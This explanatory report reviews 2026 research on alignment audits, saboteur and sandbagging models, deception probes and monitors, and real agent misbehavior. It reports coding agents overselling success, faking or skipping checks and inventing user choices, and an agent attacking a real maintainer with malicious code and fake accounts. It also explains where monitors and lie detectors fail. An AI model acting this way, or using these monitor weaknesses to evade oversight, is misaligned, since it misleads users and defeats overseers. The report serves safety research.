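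Long transcripts can have a similar effect within a single reading. On a hard set of 20 planted attacks, the monitor caught 87% when it read each attack alone. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless transcript came before the attack, and 32% when another 200,000 also came after it. Anthropic considers the last condition less realistic, because its monitor reads a long transcript several times as the work proceeds. On another set of attacks, the monitor caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens in front. Long transcripts therefore seem to reduce detection of some attacks much more than others.

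Overseers can also miss misbehavior because they never search the transcripts that contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had an AI agent search for transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set, which contained a fourth incident. Better summaries would not have helped, since nobody had scanned those transcripts.

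### What three catches and no false alarms can establish

The audit caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models, but a much worse audit could have done the same by luck. An audit that catches each saboteur with probability H catches all three with probability H³. This is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for each end of an exact 95% interval, when H is 29%, so the interval for the hit rate starts there. Likewise, an audit that wrongly flags each benign model with probability F clears both with probability (1 − F)², which falls to about 2.5% when F is 84%.

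| | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, Bowman with the automated agent | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Hit rate, automated agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| False-alarm rate, Bowman with the automated agent | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |

The first two intervals overlap so much that the counts alone do not show that a human reader helps. Bowman found specific transcripts that the summaries had left out, which is better evidence.

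Even these wide intervals are optimistic, because they treat the three saboteurs as independent draws from all the saboteurs the audit might face. All three came from one starting model and one training method, and two of them learned from the same instructions. The game also tested only one auditor. To show with 95% confidence that the hit rate exceeds 90%, Anthropic would need about 35 catches and no misses, but an auditor who has learned the answers can't play again with the same models. *AuditBench* (2026) describes this limit on replaying as a drawback of games with human auditors, and offers a collection of models with planted behaviors for comparing automated tools repeatedly.

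What the auditor knew also affects how impressive five correct answers are. Bowman knew he was looking for models trained to sabotage Anthropic, which probably helped him, as it helped the phishing participants who knew what the study was about. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they also knew that exactly three were saboteurs. Knowing the number could not have produced the incriminating transcripts, so the three catches don't depend on it. It could matter more for the benign models, because an auditor who has found three saboteurs and knows there are only three can clear the other two without examining them.

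In a real audit, nobody tells the auditor that there are saboteurs. Saboteurs would probably also be much rarer than three in five, and auditors may miss a larger share of them for that reason, as baggage screeners and radiologists do when targets are rare.

### Easier than a real audit, and harder

The game also differed from a real audit in how the models behaved. The saboteurs were supposed to act only against Anthropic, but they also misbehaved in some unrelated coding tasks, which gave the automated agent more chances to catch them. The agent got some of its evidence by writing the start of a model's response and letting the model finish it, a technique that may work only on models made this way. Treutlein and colleagues think the audit would probably have succeeded anyway, since Bowman also found open acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

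In another respect, the game was harder because the benign models misbehaved more than the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. All three saboteurs would have stood out by their average scores against the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, and the automated agent would not have needed Bowman.

Average scores alone would not be enough in practice. A company that compared each new model's average with the last released model's would have flagged the two benign models along with the three saboteurs, and somebody would still have had to read transcripts to tell them apart.

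### When the planted model is hard to find

Anthropic has used the saboteur game and earlier exercises to argue that its audits work. In a February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that its methods catch the large majority, if not all, of the concerning behaviors it had studied, at least in weaker models. Two months later, the Mythos update reported that the audit had missed a model that researchers trained to introduce bugs into code only after it had worked in several separate sessions with the same memory file.

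The table compares these exercises with a game by another group. A dash means no figure is available.

| Planted models | Auditor | Caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with instructions to behave oddly | Automated agent | 7 of 10 | – |
| Four with subtle faults from realistic training | Automated agent, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 | Milder concerns about 4 of 4 |
| Three overt saboteurs | Automated agent and one person | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
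| One saboteur triggered by its memory file | Anthropic's audit | 0 of 1 | – |
| Two that hid their abilities (Taylor and colleagues) | Team of three or four people | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The Mythos update says that auditing detected the misaligned models in all the exercises before the miss. That is generous for the first row, where the automated agent missed three of ten. One of those three deliberately did poor research that could pass for ordinary weakness, and Anthropic considers this case relevant to sabotage.

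The memory-file model shows why more transcripts don't always help. If a model sabotages openly in one transcript in 1,000, a batch of 2,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one example. At one in 10,000, the chance is 18%. If the trigger never occurs during the audit, the chance is zero however many transcripts the agent produces. The researchers had not even trained this model to hide what it did or to avoid mentioning it elsewhere.

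Anthropic points out that its monitoring of agents at work catches this model's sabotage, and that its staff do not currently use models in a way that would trigger it. Both points are reasonable, but the second holds only until the company introduces a new tool with persistent memory, and the first depends on a monitor with weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged all three overt saboteurs from the January game, but a different one caught almost none of the attacks that used a METR tester's best strategy.

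The game in the last row of the table is the closest match to Anthropic's, with five models and a blinded team, but the opponents tried to win. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), two of the models were sandbaggers, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability in tests. The opponents trained them to imitate a weaker model. They also gave two of the three benign models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

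The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% sure that each benign model was a sandbagger, and the only model they recommended for release was a sandbagger. In a second phase, they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, this game can't give a reliable hit rate either, because it had only two sandbaggers and one team of auditors. But it shows that an audit's result can change completely when someone designs the models to defeat it.

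The decoys also show why auditing games need benign models that look suspicious. An auditor rewarded only for finding problems will report them even in benign models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They had to include benign models to keep false alarms low. They also note that in AuditBench, production auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist them.

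### When the sabotage looks like a mistake

All three of Anthropic's saboteurs left at least some unmistakable evidence, but a saboteur that only makes plausible research mistakes might leave none. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested this harder case with a human expert in place of a malicious AI. The expert answered ten new research questions honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions.

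Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of these projects with AI assistance. Each audit covered one project and allowed 90 minutes of active work. The auditors had the code, the results and a log of the work, and they could run their own experiments. They knew that half of the projects were sabotaged, and they learned the right answer after each audit.

The auditors did little better than chance. In a random pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59% of the time, with a 95% interval from 37% to 77%. With a cut-off of 50% suspicion, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, a d' of about 0.5. At these rates, if one project in 100 were sabotaged, about 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

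Auditors who caught one planted flaw could still miss others. In a project on predicting how training changes a model, the expert planted six flaws, three of them serious. All five auditors found one of the serious flaws, a learning rate that was too low, within half an hour because the expert had carelessly run a comparison that exposed it. None identified the other two. Across all projects, auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they had the chance, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws.

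The strongest AI auditors probably did better than the people, though the advantage isn't certain because the test covered only ten research questions. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked a sabotaged project above an honest one 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the flaws, without running any experiments. In an earlier benchmark, *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, the best AI auditor scored 77% on the ranking measure, slightly ahead of AI-assisted people. The human reader who was essential in Anthropic's January game may therefore matter less as models improve, at least for spotting technical flaws. But people and AI auditors missed different flaws, so using both still helps.

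The expert knew the honest result before planning each sabotage, which a real saboteur often would not. On the other hand, the rules required sabotage on nearly every question, while a real saboteur could attack only when it expected to escape detection. No human or AI auditor identified any planted flaw in the two attacks that the expert had rated hardest to catch. Auditors were no less suspicious of those projects than usual, but two attacks are too few to show whether being selective helps a saboteur avoid suspicion.

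These auditors judged one project at a time, but an audit of a model can average suspicion across many of its projects. If every project by a saboteur looks slightly worse than honest work, averaging 16 independent audits would raise d' from 0.5 to 2. If the saboteur sabotaged only one project in eight, the same averaging would give a d' of only about 0.25. An auditor looking for frequent, subtle sabotage should compare averages, and one looking for rare, blatant sabotage should read the worst transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents investigate effectively by comparing averages.

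### How far Anthropic's inference holds

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They do not extend this conclusion to models that make only subtle mistakes, have learned to hide their aims, or behave well when they recognize a test.

Within those limits, the inference is plausible. The audit used Anthropic's normal tools and its usual kind of auditor, and it found open sabotage even by models that rarely committed it in ordinary coding sessions. The inference is weakest when extended from these three models to a model that came to oppose Anthropic without anyone intending it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes Anthropic's earlier automated auditors, warns that behaviors planted by researchers may not represent the ones that arise naturally. The game works best as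 a check for serious defects in the audit. Catching such easy targets is reassuring because missing them would have been alarming, but it is little evidence of how the audit would do against harder ones.

How much reassurance a clean audit of a real model provides depends on the hit rate for the saboteurs that might exist:

odds of sabotage after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is a saboteur, and its audit never flags benign models. If the audit catches 90% of saboteurs, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.5%. If it catches only 29%, the lowest rate that fits the January result, the chance falls only to 3.6%. If half of possible saboteurs would hide too well for the audit to catch, and it catches 90% of the rest, the chance falls to 2.8%. Catching more of the rest would barely lower that figure, because nearly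 all the remaining risk comes from the hidden saboteurs.

Anthropic's safety case still relies partly on the audits. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the company's alignment assessment as one of several grounds for considering severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely. The report treats misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk, which is consistent with the result from the memory-file model. METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it relied only on the report itself and so did not test the audit independently.

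An outside group could test the audit by training its own models to sabotage and secretly adding them to Anthropic's routine audits. These could include models that hide their sabotage, wait for a trigger or make only plausible mistakes. The group would choose how many to add in each round, sometimes none, and identify them only after several rounds, so the auditors would have to judge each model on its own evidence.

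## Deception classifiers tested on staged lies

An audit would be much easier if a program could tell when a model was lying. An auditor could ask the model whether it was sabotaging its work, then use the program to check whether the answer was honest. Researchers have built many of these programs, called deception classifiers, but have mostly tested them on lies that testers staged.

### How a classifier turns a response into a flag

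A transcript classifier is usually a language model that reads another model's conversation and rates how likely that model is to have lied. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro rate transcripts from 0 to 10 and counted a rating of 8 or more as a flag.

A probe instead reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

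score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer of the model, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. To find the weights, researchers record the activations for answers they have labeled as lies or as honest, then adjust the weights until the lies tend to score higher. The trained probe typically averages its scores over a response and flags the response if the average exceeds a threshold. The probe needs very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. It could also catch a lie that can't be detected from the text alone.

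### Why a high AUC can hide a poor hit rate

Researchers often compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. As the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise from 0% to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every honest answer scored higher than every lie.

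The AUC covers all false-alarm rates, including many that no company would accept. Developers usually aim for a false-alarm rate of 1% or less because real lies may be rare. The table shows the hit rates for three AUCs, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, so AUC = Φ(d'/√2).

| AUC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
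| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

A deception classifier with a high AUC can still miss every lie when its threshold is set to flag few honest answers. If 5% of honest answers score higher than every lie and the other 95% score lower than every lie, the AUC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags fewer than 5% of honest answers catches no lies.

A threshold can also fail when developers set it on one kind of text and use it on another. The classifier in the bottom row has a hit rate of 83% at a threshold that gives 1% false alarms. If all scores, for both lies and honest answers, are one standard deviation lower in a new kind of conversation, the AUC is still 0.99 but the hit rate drops to 49%. If they are one standard deviation higher, false alarms rise to 9%.

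In an extreme case reported in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a conventional probe had an AUC of 0.936 on a set of 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. If the probe's scores were normally distributed, that AUC would mean a hit rate of about 43% at 1% false alarms. But the probe caught none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

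### A 2025 result that depended on the threshold

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. They trained the probe on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The tests included role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues repeated the work in 2026 and found a discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from ordinary responses. When the threshold was reset to flag 1% of whole ordinary responses, the hit rate on the role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The old threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The AUC did not change, because it does not depend on the threshold.

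### The lies that probes missed

Late in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models.

| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model lies because the prompt tells it to |
| Convincing game | The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
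| Insider trading | A model playing a trading bot hides from its boss that it used inside information |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question |
| Gender secret | A specially trained model denies knowing the user's gender |
| Soft trigger | A specially trained model answers falsely when a trigger appears |

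On most of these datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than chance at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. They did worst on the knowledge report, where the benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in a model from the French company Mistral, with AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19 for five kinds of probe. Reversing the scores would fix the results on this dataset but make the probes wrong on others, such as the convincing game. These probes had been trained on a different kind of lie. A probe trained on half of the knowledge-report answers reached an AUC of about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect the lies.

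The strongest classifier on Liars' Bench overall was a language model that read the transcripts, but it also failed on the knowledge report. The sentence "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether the model that wrote it is lying or telling the truth.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to solve this in November 2026. They had models play characters who falsely deny knowing things and characters who are honest about what they know, then used the difference in activations as a classifier. On Llama, the classifier flagged 88% of the knowledge-report lies but also 95% of the honest statements of ignorance, so it was detecting denials rather than lies.

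They also set a separate threshold for each dataset, so that each classifier flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. None of the six classifiers they compared this way caught half of the lies on any of the four models. The best averaged 47% on Llama, and a conventional probe averaged 32%. Poorly placed thresholds are therefore only part of the problem.

Their main classifier averaged an AUC of 0.91 on Llama's five prompted datasets. On eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest with different models, it averaged 0.66, which would have placed it 16th of 30. A conventional probe reached 0.78. The contest's best methods used more than a single linear score, for instance by having the suspect model judge its own transcript.

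### Detecting instructions instead of lies

Testers often produce staged lies by telling a model to lie or to play a liar, so a probe may learn to detect those instructions rather than the lying.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions in the role of people who believe falsehoods, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared these answers with the same models' ordinary, correct answers. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested looked good, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But only the false answers came with a role-playing prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt.

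The researchers then put the true and false answers under the same role-playing prompt. The 2025 probe's AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.44. Cooney and colleagues had designed another probe to read the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", and its AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.33.

Another test separated truth from obedience. A prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the correct answer as the lie, with AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, apparently because they were responding partly to disobedience. That is a serious flaw in an overseer of AI agents, since an agent could sabotage its work while following every formatting instruction. The one exception ranked answers backward on two of the other tests.

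von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on examples in which the model had orders to give false answers, so that obedience no longer went with truth. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on the role-playing answers, whichever prompt they came with. Its perfect scores on the obedience test and two similar ones are less impressive, because they designed its training to pass them. They expect that other misleading patterns remain to be found.

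### Lies that come from training

An agent with a hidden goal would lie without any instruction in its prompt. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies in which the model's private reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on trained ones, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If false alarms stayed at 1%, the probe caught only about 5% of the trained lies. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The "Did you lie?" probe's balanced accuracy also fell less, from 81% to 65%. The transcript classifier reached 82%, but it could read the private reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies that were evident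 from that reasoning.

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reported much better results in the same kind of test. The researchers used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though only one had it, and removed the reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike. Their best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The conclusion that probes fail on lies learned in training therefore no longer holds for the strongest probes.

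Two changes probably helped. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and performance improved as they added more. Their best probe also uses a small neural network that reads many tokens across six layers, rather than a weighted sum from one layer.

The same probes did well on agents. In 14 simulated workplaces, some agents had a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. The best probe identified steps taken after an agent had begun its side task with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. If scores are normally distributed, this small difference means catching 79% of these steps instead of 69% at a 1% false alarm rate.

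The test was easier than a company's task in two ways. The agents were told to pursue the side task, so the probe could have been responding partly to those instructions. The researchers also adapted the probe to the test. After each step, they compared its scores for a "Yes" and a "No" answer to a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" In a second set of simulated workplaces, such broad questions caused false alarms in long sessions, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A company that doesn't know what an agent might do couldn't tailor its question this way.

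### Whether a staged lie is a lie

All of these scores depend on labels marking which answers are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, the most dangerous kind, in which a model tries to make someone believe a falsehood to achieve something. Labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do. The researchers describe several ways the label can be wrong.

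A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing so by reflex. It may be more like a stick insect, which misleads birds without intending anything, than a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

A model that makes a false statement in a staged test may be writing fiction rather than lying. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a description of the agent snapping to attention and keeping a calm face. When researchers asked Gemini what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

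A model that gives a wrong answer in a staged test may be obeying rather than trying to deceive. In an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, a user asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help make a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with one letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that wanted to fool the user would not have revealed.

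The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, the claim was honest.

Cooney and colleagues later found signs of such problems in existing tests. They surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game were among them. Cooney and colleagues also checked the harm-pressure choice dataset for Llama with an AI model, which flagged the official correct answer as questionable for 34% of the supposed lies. If all the flagged cases were really honest answers, a perfect classifier would appear to catch only 66% of the lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, and Cooney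 and colleagues are unsure how much the errors matter.

Using the model's private reasoning to label lies helps, but it misses lies that the model never spells out there. It also makes the test partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Testers can prove that a model is lying only if they can already detect the lie in some way, so a test set will lack the lies that are hardest to detect.

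### The case for using staged lies anyway

Staged lies could still share features with real ones. A model that says something false may represent the truth internally in a similar way whether it is following orders, playing a part or protecting a goal. If so, a probe trained on staged lies would also work on real ones, even if some of the training labels were wrong. Smith and colleagues accept that this might happen, but they object that nobody can currently check whether it has.

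Some evidence suggests that different kinds of lies share features that probes can detect. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that a probe built on one family of models worked on two others. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mostly on statements that contradicted something earlier in the conversation, and the probes detected lies about hidden goals. These results show that some staged lies resemble each other, but the resemblance could come from the staging, as it did when probes recognized role-playing prompts.

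Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes detected lies by well-known open-weight models about politically sensitive topics. Testers applied pressure to bring out these lies but hadn't trained the models to tell them. These lies are closer to a real case than instructed lies are, so detecting them is more persuasive evidence.

A stronger test would use lies that agents told during ordinary work, without any instruction to deceive. Researchers would fix the probe and its threshold beforehand, using only staged lies. They would need independent evidence that the agent knew the truth, and honest statements from similar sessions for comparison. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stayed close to those in the staged test, that would support using staged lies. A small sample would reveal a large drop in the hit rate. If the probe caught 32 of 40 such lies, the 95% confidence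 interval for the hit rate would run from about 65% to 90%.

Smith and colleagues suggest another test, which doesn't use labels. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. The detector must not simply recognize players' roles, since in a game such as Werewolf the role largely determines who lies.

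How much the labels matter depends on how a company uses the classifier. If it wants an extra alarm for harmful actions, it can judge the classifier by how many of those actions are caught, even if the classifier responds to general misbehavior rather than to lying. But if the company cites a lack of alerts as evidence that its model has no hidden goals, it needs to know that the classifier detects what the model believes.

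Phishing tests also use staged attacks, and their results may not carry over to real ones. But phishing researchers can check this more easily because they have many real attacks for comparison, such as those that staff reported in Lain and colleagues' trial. An investigator can confirm that an email is phishing by following its link to a fake login page, without knowing what the criminal believed.

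Some AI lies are fairly easy to confirm. If an agent reads a log showing that three tests failed and then reports that they all passed, the transcript contains both the fact and the false statement. The agent might have misread the log, so this doesn't prove intent, but a developer could collect such cases from ordinary work and test classifiers on them. A developer can't collect denials of a hidden goal this way, because nothing in the transcript contradicts them.

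### What replaces fatigue

A fixed classifier doesn't get tired or bored, or grow less suspicious when lies are rare, but its performance depends heavily on its training examples.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe raised the AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Using the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. To get that gain in practice, a company would have to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

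Evidence is divided on whether mixing several kinds of lie in training helps. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on invented facts, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and the full mixture was not the best on any of their four test sets. They used only 1,000 training examples and simple probes, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more data and larger probes. Variety may therefore help only with enough data and a probe complex enough to learn several patterns.

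The threshold also depends on the mix of cases used to set it. Several of these studies used a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, which may score very differently from an agent's long coding session. Developers can easily correct this by using their own transcripts. If they score 10,000 recent transcripts and set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, the classifier will flag about 1% of similar traffic. One or two undiscovered lies in the sample would barely change the threshold. Developers still need known lies to measure the hit rate.

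## Agent misbehavior that nobody planted: live coding sessions and the incidents of July 2026

Agents sometimes lie and cut corners in ordinary work, without any tester arranging it. In the second half of 2026, researchers searched for such cases in 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some sessions came from the researchers' own work and others from a public dataset called SWE-chat.

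They looked for two kinds of misbehavior. An agent oversold its success if its report would mislead a reasonable user, for example by saying that tests had passed when the agent had never run them. It evaded monitoring if it weakened, skipped or faked a check on its own work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

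In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one session, the tool an agent used to ask its user questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file as the user's decisions.

### How the judges worked, and what they could miss

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. Another model had drafted the rubrics from the researchers' descriptions, and the researchers reviewed and rewrote them by hand. They tested the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe, and compared the judge's verdicts with their own labels on a small set. After several rounds of this, they gave every severe case to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

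Most of this checking was meant to remove false alarms. The second model saw only cases that the first had flagged, so it could never recover one that the first had missed. The flagged cases are therefore probably real, but nobody knows what share of all severe cases they represent. That share is the judge's hit rate, and the true rate of misbehavior depends on it:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / hit rate

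Suppose 90% of the flags for monitor evasion are correct. The published count then fits a true rate of 1.9% if the judge catches 90% of severe cases, or 5.7% if it catches only 30%.

The judge probably missed some cases. The researchers found lies by omission hard to detect, because finding one required checking the whole transcript for something the agent should have done. They also called a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it was, and transcripts often don't show how much a skipped test mattered.

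Because this misbehavior is so common, the hit rate is fairly easy to estimate. The researchers could ask experts to read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that the judge had passed. If the experts found ten severe cases of monitor evasion, the hit rate would be about 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 80%. This estimate assumes that the flags are correct and the experts miss nothing.

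The 1.9% rate is also hard to apply elsewhere. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had given the agents explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. If only a quarter of sessions had a review process, the rate among those would be 7.6%.

### A staged test with a different motive

Lynch and colleagues ran a staged test in a similar setting at about the same time. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they had agents at a fictional AI lab work on an experiment designed to provoke an objection. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models did not do so in any of their 200 runs.

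Those zeros would not have ruled out misbehavior in 2% of real sessions. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time, a set of 20 runs will contain no misbehavior about two times in three. Even when pooled across the ten models, the results are consistent with an average rate of up to about 1.8%.

The agents' motives also differed. In the staged test, an agent had a reason to oppose the project, whereas agents in the live sessions often skipped a check because they considered it excessive for a small change. They called the shortcut "pragmatic" or "expedient." A monitor that looks for hostility toward the user could easily miss these shortcuts.

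Another result of the staged test matches the live sessions better. The 11 models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro openly made unauthorized changes in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs, which suggested that agents would overrule people fairly often, even if most didn't hide it. These rates aren't forecasts, though, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures.

### A cybersecurity exercise that reached real people

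Misbehavior in a test can also be unplanned. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took action against real people or organizations unconnected to the exercise.

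Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The tenth was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

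AISI's security team noticed the behavior on the morning of July 28, three days after it began. Its general security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff then reviewed the agent's activity, found the malicious code and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked, so no hit rate could have predicted the outcome. The alert responded to unusual traffic rather than to the attack itself, and a less conspicuous attack might have lasted longer.

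Earlier staged tests had given partial warnings about the agents. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in an AI lab. That test covered a different task and earlier models. In a later version, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

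A test of cheating was closer to what happened in July. On July 22, three days before the first unsanctioned action, Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. That result made it reasonable to expect agents to break the rules of the July exercise. But the study gave no rate for deceiving strangers, which is very different from breaking the rules of a puzzle.

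### Replaying the attack

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach a real person.

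The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

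Yet Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when the researchers stopped and asked about an attack. After about four additions, most of its answers described an attack as harmful to a real person and outside the task. Five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also frequently attacked when their own answers described the attack as harmful. Testing a model with questions about right and wrong can therefore be a poor way to predict what it does in the middle of a long task.

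Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human developers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favoring the same conclusion. They describe this as "motivated reasoning" in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. That fits the evidence, although they had to rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

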